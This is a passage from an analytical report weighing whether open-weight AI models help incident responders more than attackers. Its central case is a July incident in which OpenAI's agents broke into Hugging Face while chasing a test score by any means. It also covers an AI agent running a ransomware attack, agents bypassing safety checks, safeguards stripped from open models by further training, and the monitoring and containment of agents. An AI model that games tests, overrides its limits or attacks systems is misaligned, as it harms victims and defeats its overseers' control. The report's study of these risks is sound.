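A successful correction may not last. Casper and colleagues report that further training can bring back harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe when released, even if the person training them intends no harm. A hospital that trains a corrected model on its own paperwork could therefore weaken the correction by accident, so it would have to repeat the safety tests after each round of training.

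Old copies are the remaining problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 organisations run a faulty open-weight model. The developer publishes a corrected version, and each week 5% of those still using the old one switch. If all of them eventually intend to switch, about 70 will still have the faulty version after a year:

1,000 × 0.95⁵² ≈ 69

If 100 of the organisations never update, about 160 will still be using the uncorrected version after a year. Those 100 may also be the least careful about what their agents can do. The provider of a hosted model could move all 1,000 customers to the corrected version, although some customers' own software might stop working properly with it.

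Models derived from the faulty one add to the number that need repair. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through several rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes in different countries. A company that has trained its own version would lose its changes if it installed the developer's replacement, so it has to repeat its training on the replacement or apply its own correction. OpenAI could stop its derived models on 25 July because it controlled them.

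In urgent cases, changing the harness is usually quicker than changing the model. For example, the operator of a hosted or open-weight model can write a change that removes an agent's permission to delete files in an afternoon, and test it directly. The provider of a hosted model can also put a new filter in front of it for all customers, but the developer of an open-weight model can only recommend one.

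### Research on lasting safeguards and tracing

Casper and colleagues describe 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. Much of the research aims to build safeguards into the weights, because users can switch off any separate filter that comes with a model.

Several teams have filtered dangerous material out of training data to reduce what models know about biological threats. O'Brien's team developed a method that needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents. Another team tried filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can produce fairly durable safeguards when it removes a whole area of science or engineering. It has worked less well for general tendencies, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests.

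The July attack combined hacking skill with a tendency to pursue a test score by any available means. Filtering has a poor record with tendencies, and Casper and colleagues list hacking as an open question because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model trained without that knowledge might be a less dangerous agent, but it would probably also have been less useful to Hugging Face's investigators.

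Filtering also has to happen before or during training, because researchers have found it hard to remove something once a model has learned it. Developers may not discover that a filter failed until the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again. Filtering is therefore better suited to making the next model safer than to repairing one already in circulation.

Other researchers train models to resist later tampering. Casper and colleagues expect such methods to make harmful changes take more work, but write that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards. People have already made versions of thousands of open-weight text models with the safeguards removed. Delaying harmful changes could still help defenders if it gave them enough time to prepare, but it would not take the model out of circulation.

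Tracing is at an early stage too. Researchers want to tell which original model a modified copy came from, and to measure where open-weight models spread and what people use them for. Casper and colleagues call this an unsolved problem and say long supply chains make it harder to establish who is accountable for harm. Better tracing could help a victim learn which model attacked it, but investigators would still need account records or other evidence from outside the model to find the operator.

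Developers can also release a model in stages, giving some users limited access before publishing the weights. If those users find that the model misbehaves, the developer can still withdraw it or change the safeguards, which is no longer possible once the weights are published.

### Repairing or retiring one's own copy

Supporters of openness can answer that central control also leaves users waiting for the vendor to act. Users with their own copy of an open-weight model can correct, replace or retire it immediately. Casper and colleagues list the freedom to use and adapt models without central control as one of the main benefits of open-weight models.

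If a company's coding agent starts to bypass safety checks and the agent uses an open-weight model, the company can return to an earlier version it has kept or train the current one on examples of the correct behaviour. It can do this even if the model's developer has gone out of business or doesn't regard the behaviour as a fault. With a hosted model, the company may have to wait for the provider to act, and the provider may already have withdrawn the earlier version.

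A customer of a hosted model can also stop using it at any time and change its own harness and permissions. Open weights also let a company alter the model and keep a chosen version. This is an advantage for a company with skilled staff and good tests, but a company without them could make its model worse or fail to notice that a repair hadn't worked. If many companies make their own repairs, each also has to pay for its own testing unless they share and trust one another's results.

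The reply is strongest when the owner bears the harm, as when an agent deletes its own company's backups, and weaker when the agent attacks someone else. If the operator whose agents were attacking Hugging Face had made no repairs, other owners' repairs would not help Hugging Face. Local control lets careful owners act sooner, but it doesn't let victims force a careless owner to act.

### The US agencies' ten practices

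In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which advises on handling incidents like OpenAI's through ten voluntary practices. It uses "super intelligence", or SI, where most other sources would write "AI".

| Stage | Practices |
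|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Make staff and the organisation ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Test and secure the monitoring systems |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence<br>6. Reduce and shut down unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Check and strengthen containment before restarting agents |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify the government<br>10. Share information publicly |

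The practices cover what the document calls SI control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules or security controls. The document counts near misses separately. The definition would include the July attack. It excludes attacks ordered by a malicious operator and cases in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads, because the agent is then following someone's orders.

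Many of the technical controls address weaknesses that the July agents exploited. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend infrastructure that developers use once and discard, which would have left fewer keys and messages for later agents to find. They also advise developers to limit communication between agents, allow connections only to approved addresses, and assume that agents will often find and exploit configuration mistakes. Developers should decide in advance how to respond to particular situations and automate the response where possible. In June, by contrast, OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide for themselves whether to stop the test.

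Practice 7 addresses restarts like OpenAI's on 7 July. The guidance also recommends that senior executives take part in decisions to pause or restart work (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). It cautions developers against relying only on other AI systems to monitor their agents. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress that leading companies now rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because there is too much data for people to read.

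The document also encourages developers to work with independent auditors. Johnson reports that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few small organisations, including METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established incident response firms more. Those firms have more experience securing networks, but that does not necessarily qualify them to explain why a model misbehaved.

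Most of this advice assumes that one organisation controls the agent. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) focuses especially on models that developers have not yet deployed and on those with reduced safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model could follow all of its practices before release. After release, whoever ran an agent would decide whether to shut it down, and the document says only that its practices "may also apply" to such deployers. It also tells developers to watch for ways agents could copy the model's weights, but once the weights are public, guarding them no longer limits where the model can run.

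Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the advice for leaving victims exposed. This criticism is largely fair. The document does advise developers to coordinate with affected parties and set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents, which might have helped Hugging Face if the company had known which developer to contact. But these instructions are for the organisation whose agent caused the harm, and they do not explain how victims can contain an agent whose operator they cannot identify.

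In December, CISA reported intrusions by AI agents across government and critical infrastructure, and called for faster containment, tighter access controls and advance authorisation, according to *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026). Authorising containment in advance would presumably let staff disconnect a system at the weekend without first finding a manager to approve it. A victim can disconnect its systems whether the agent runs on a hosted model or an open-weight one.

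## Whether openness helps attackers more than responders

A victim can cut off an agent that runs on an open-weight model, but nobody can recall the model. The fourth premise of the case for openness is that open weights still help responders enough to outweigh both the help to attackers and the loss of central control. In Anderson's terms, openness has to speed up defenders more than attackers. Both speed-ups are hard to measure for AI, so the debate relies on frameworks for comparing them, a few documented attacks, and estimates of how far open models trail closed ones.

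### Why software's disclosure rules may not suit AI

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called this staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics also drew on computer security to argue for immediate release. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) questions whether rules developed for software flaws suit AI research, and lists the factors that determine whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more.

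| Factor | Attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge without publication | Would they discover it themselves or get it from each other? | Would they find it, or know about the threat, anyway? |
| Ability to use it | Can they understand it, and is it enough to act on? | Can they understand it and turn it into a defence? |
| Extra effort | | How many more people will work on a solution? |
| Solutions | | Does an effective defence exist? |
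| Adoption | | What does it cost to get the defence to everyone who needs it? |

Software flaws favor responders on the last two rows of the table. Developers can often write a patch within weeks, which removes the flaw and reaches users through automatic updates. By contrast, when a researcher published a weakness in buildings' master-key systems in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

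Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often resembles the locks, because it exploits social habits. For example, criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. No company can patch people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Software that detects fake voices might have to monitor every call, and would sometimes flag genuine calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security.

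Studies of patching found long delays before users were safe, so disclosure works less well for software than the comparison with AI assumes. The gap between the two is therefore smaller, but this doesn't mean that disclosure works any better for AI.

A more important objection is that many AI incidents don't depend on social habits. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face through flaws in software and its configuration, which engineers can fix. An open-weight model is also a tool, not only a piece of knowledge. Hugging Face's investigators benefited from GLM-5.2 without learning anything from it about how to prevent the next attack. The framework doesn't obviously account for this benefit, and it excludes wider ones, such as economic growth and scientific progress, by design.

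Shevlane and Dafoe also describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are capable enough to use a publication but could not have produced it themselves. Published weights are especially useful to those who can afford to run a model but not to train one. A criminal group with rented hardware might be in this position, while a state with its own AI laboratory might not need the release. Many responders are in this zone too, such as a security firm that could run GLM-5.2 during an emergency but could not train an equivalent.

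In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe extend their framework from deliberate misuse to careless use, which is closer to the case of a misbehaving agent. They note that a key solution to careless use is to fix the technology itself, before publishing it if necessary. This is a reason to delay an open-weight release until testing is complete, because a later repair may not reach every copy.

### Marginal risk and its baseline

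Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose six steps for analysing the marginal risk of an open model:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Establish which defences exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the addition.
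6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also applied the framework themselves to two kinds of harm. They found that open models had added considerably to the risk of fake sexual images, because the models let people with little skill target specific individuals and there was no good defence. They judged the added risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had automated tools, and the provider of a closed model would struggle to distinguish an attacker's searches from a defender's. Defenders also have better access to their own systems, so they can use AI to monitor them.

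Kapoor and colleagues state that this second judgement assumes defenders will keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improvements in models will not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. The assumption about access did not hold in the July attack, because the agents had an unreleased model and faced fewer refusals than the defenders.

As Bengio and colleagues warned, small increases can also add up, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each new open model led to 5% more successful attacks than the models already available, there would be 63% more successful attacks after ten releases than at the start (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

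When developers say that somebody else would soon publish the same thing, Shevlane and Dafoe reply that researchers should ignore this possibility and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. That avoids the problem of the moving baseline, but a single developer cannot decide for the field. If Moonshot withheld a model and Z.ai released a similar one a month later, Moonshot's restraint would have delayed the public's access to such a model by a month. The rule is more useful for governments, or for companies that can agree with each other.

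Researchers also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues ask for evidence that open models add to the risk. Özcan and colleagues want developers to demonstrate safety before a release, and argue that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. Demanding more evidence before a release is reasonable because a release is irreversible, but some benefits become clear only afterwards. For example, few people would have predicted in June 2026 that a victim of OpenAI's agents would need GLM-5.2 to read its own logs.

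Even a complete analysis of marginal risk would not settle the fourth premise. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not compare the added risk with the benefits of a release or the downsides of withholding it, and that it cannot cover threats nobody has thought of.

### Which models attackers use

Some documented attacks used hosted models. OSS Malta's *AI-Fueled Cyberattack* summarises Anthropic's report that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's hosted coding agent, against about 30 targets around the world. The group did this even though Anthropic could monitor the service.

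In other cases the model is unknown. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the security company Sysdig considers the first ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. The agent broke into one company's server and then used it to attack a separate database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted whole databases and left a ransom note. But it never saved the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying.

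Sysdig's evidence that an AI carried out the ransomware attack includes code full of explanatory comments and how quickly the agent corrected its mistakes, in one case going from a failed login to a working solution in 31 seconds. *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) describes the operation as having no human at the keyboard. Someone must still have set the agent up, and Sysdig could not see its instructions or configuration. Sysdig can't tell, for example, whether the model put the Bitcoin address in the ransom note by mistake or the operator chose it, because the address is also a standard example in technical documentation.

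Clark does not name the model that ran the attack. The agent searched the first server for keys to services from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google, among others, so its operator may have valued access to hosted models. This does not show that the attack used one. Clark points out that an attacker who runs an agent on stolen access pays almost nothing, which removes one of the main advantages of an open-weight model.

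Attacks involving AI have continued since then. In November 2026, Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* described a ransomware attack in which a person and an AI agent split the work.

Published cases probably understate the use of open-weight models. A hosted model's provider can notice misuse in its own records and report it, but the developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with their own copies. If criminals carried out 100 attacks with hosted models and 100 with open ones, and investigators identified the model in 20 of the hosted cases but only two of the open ones, published cases would show ten times as many attacks with hosted models.

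Tests give some idea of what attackers could gain from open models. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dangerous biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also reports that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of open models.

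AISI also found that open models cost less to use. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. The simulated networks had no one trying to stop the attack, so an attack on a well-protected company would be less likely to succeed.

An attacker with an open-weight model therefore has few refusals to overcome, no account to lose and low costs. The documented attacks show that criminals and spies can manage without these advantages. Estimating marginal risk also requires knowing how many additional attacks open models make possible, which cannot be determined from these cases.

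### Does the capability gap give defenders time?

Open models usually reach a given level of ability some months after closed ones. AISI argues that this delay gives defenders time to prepare, because those with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

How far open models trail closed ones depends on the ability being measured. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses scores from the same testing company and puts the gap at almost ten months for DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024.

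The gap seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, put it at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI estimated four to seven months in July. The two groups used different tests and models, so the difference between their estimates does not show that the gap has grown. If Epoch AI's estimate also applied to Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the closed models whose hacking skills jumped in April 2026, open models would have caught up with them in October or November. AISI warns that its results cannot predict whether open models will match those jumps.

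Whether the gap is long enough depends on how quickly a defender can use it:

time to spare = capability gap − (time to get access + time to find flaws + time to repair + time to adopt the repair)

The table compares two products. The figures are invented, except for the phone's 180 days, which is close to the median time Shehada and Qian found for Linux fixes to reach Pixel phones.

| Days | Browser with automatic updates | Phone |
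|---|---|---|
| Get access to the closed model | 30 | 30 |
| Find the flaws | 14 | 14 |
| Write and release repairs | 40 | 40 |
| Get users to install them | 14 | 180 |
| Total | 98 | 264 |
| To spare with a 200-day gap | 102 | −64 |
| To spare with a 90-day gap | −8 | −174 |

A gap of 200 days, roughly Epoch AI's estimate, is long enough to get the browser ready but not the phone. With a gap of three months, neither would be ready. The calculation also assumes that the defender finds the flaws that attackers would later find and has enough staff to repair them.

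Security fixes can help attackers who already have an open model. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's newer open-weight model, had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before the fixes reached users. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A developer who uses the head start to publish many fixes may therefore create new risks for users until the update arrives. Browser makers can reduce this risk by releasing fixes faster or keeping them out of the public code for longer.

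The head start also goes only to defenders who can use the better models. Hugging Face didn't have it in July, when it used an open-weight model several months behind the frontier to investigate an attack by a frontier model. Volunteers who maintain small open source projects may also lack vetted access or the time to use it. The lag between hosted and open models puts these defenders at a disadvantage, because attackers who use a hosted model through a stolen or disguised account don't have to wait for an open one.

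Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* takes the more pessimistic view that restricting closed models no longer achieves much. It discusses a warning that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats, issued by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. "Moot" goes too far, since a few months are enough to protect a product like the browser in the example, but the view is right about systems whose owners take a year to install a fix.

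### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also try to make a model less useful to attackers before releasing it. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published on 4 November 2026. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, an October 2026 article in The Next Web, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so the released model kept more than four fifths of the improvement.

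A reduction of this size could still matter in a long attack. Suppose an attack has five stages and the model's chance of completing each one equals its test score. The model would complete all five in 61% of attempts with the higher score and 35% with the lower one. But if the attacker could try five times, the chance of at least one success would be 99% with the higher score and 88% with the lower. The reduction therefore helps most when the victim notices a failed attempt and blocks the next one.

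Filtering attack material out of a model's training data may also make the model worse for incident response, because it might overlook or misinterpret an unusual step in a log. If the unfiltered version missed 5 of 100 malicious actions in a log and the filtered one missed 10, an investigator's timeline would be missing twice as many actions.

The hacking score measures skill at attacking, not investigating, so it can't show whether this happens. Moonshot could find out by giving both versions of the model the same logs from past incidents and comparing their reports with what investigators established. The test would be most useful if it included some attacks that appeared after the models were trained, since both versions might recognise famous cases.

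The loss might also be harder for defenders to reverse, because a well-resourced attacker can spend weeks retraining Kimi on attack material, while a response team in the middle of an incident doesn't have that time. Both could switch to GLM-5.3 instead, so Moonshot's decision will have a limited effect unless developers of similarly capable open models do the same.

### The dispute over policy

The July attack became a leading example in a campaign for open weights. On Friday 24 July, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies signed a letter in support of open-weight AI. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports, but Anthropic did not. Its signatories acknowledge that open weights carry real risks and call for a stronger open ecosystem instead of prohibition, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open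 Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026).

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance the following Monday with 37 founding partners. By October it had more than 120, including Hugging Face and JFrog, which develops the package server that OpenAI's agents had exploited. NVIDIA says the world needs both open and closed models, and asks policymakers to treat open ones as "defensive assets, not liabilities". It opposes "blanket restrictions" on open frontier AI but does not rule out narrower rules, and calls for strong safeguards and rigorous evaluation.

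The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open source projects and belongs to the Alliance, argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. This is a good reason to give responders better tools. But publishing the weights also gives attackers a more capable model, so the argument supports publication only where vetted access would not meet responders' needs.

NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation both overstate how much open models helped in July. NVIDIA says that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to "contain the intrusion", but Hugging Face's timeline shows that its staff had already contained it. The Linux Foundation says that the defenders could analyse and remedy the attack only because they had open models. But hosted models accepted some requests, and the rebuilding didn't depend on a model. An open-weight model did greatly speed up the analysis, which is still a good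 argument for having one available.

Anthropic is the most prominent company on the other side. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that open-weight models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because developers cannot revoke or update the weights. Axios describes the July attack as a live test of this argument, but the models involved were closed and OpenAI could shut them down. The attack shows why control matters when a capable model misbehaves, and that a company with full control may not use it in time.

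Most of the participants would profit from the policy they recommend, or from selling products that fit it.

| | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Supports open models alongside closed ones | Sells chips, so more models mean more demand |
| Hugging Face | Supports open models for defence | Hosts open models and serves companies that run them |
| Security companies in the Alliance | Support shared open tools | Sell products and services that can use them |
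| OpenAI and Google | Signed the letter | Sell mostly closed models but also publish open ones |
| Anthropic | Sceptical of open weights at the frontier | Sells closed models that compete with cheaper open ones |
| Z.ai | Supports open release with risk management | Develops the GLM models |

Axios adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and that cheap open models could reduce their profits. OpenAI's signature is somewhat more informative than NVIDIA's because signing was partly against OpenAI's interest. But signing a general letter requires little of OpenAI and does not commit it to publishing its best models.

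The dispute in Washington is also about China. Axios reported that the Trump administration was debating in July how to respond to the popularity of Chinese open-weight models. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had publicly supported open weights, while other officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models. The Linux Foundation asked policymakers to distinguish such copying from distillation, a common method of training one model on another's answers, and to aim any measures at specific, demonstrated harms.

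Copying is a separate issue from whether a model helps attackers more than responders. A ban on Chinese models in the United States could be justified as a response to unfair competition and still weaken incident response. In Raschka's comparison, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed frontier, twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. American responders who obeyed the ban would have to use older or less capable tools, while attackers could keep the copies they had already downloaded. Rules that prevented a dangerous model's release would not have this drawback, but American law can't easily impose them on developers in China.

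*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) proposes rules for how developers should assess open-weight models near the frontier. Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety and governance, wrote the framework with the Chinese developer Z.ai and published it in November. The framework lists faster incident response among the benefits of open weights, and the loss of monitoring and the removal of safeguards among the risks.

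Tse and colleagues recommend that developers set more cautious limits for an open release than for a hosted one. In an invented example, a hosted model contributes to 20 serious attacks a year, and the provider's filters and monitoring prevent another 80. Publishing the weights would remove those protections, so an open model would cause no more harm than the hosted one only if it contributed to no more than 20 attacks without them. Their framework also considers who might misuse the model, where people will use it and how well society could withstand the harm, so the same model could become safer to release as defences improve.

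Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That may be true of how often agents misbehave, but it overlooks how people can respond when they do, since nobody can recall a released model. They recognise a similar problem elsewhere in the framework, noting that repairs to an open-weight model work only if downstream developers adopt them.
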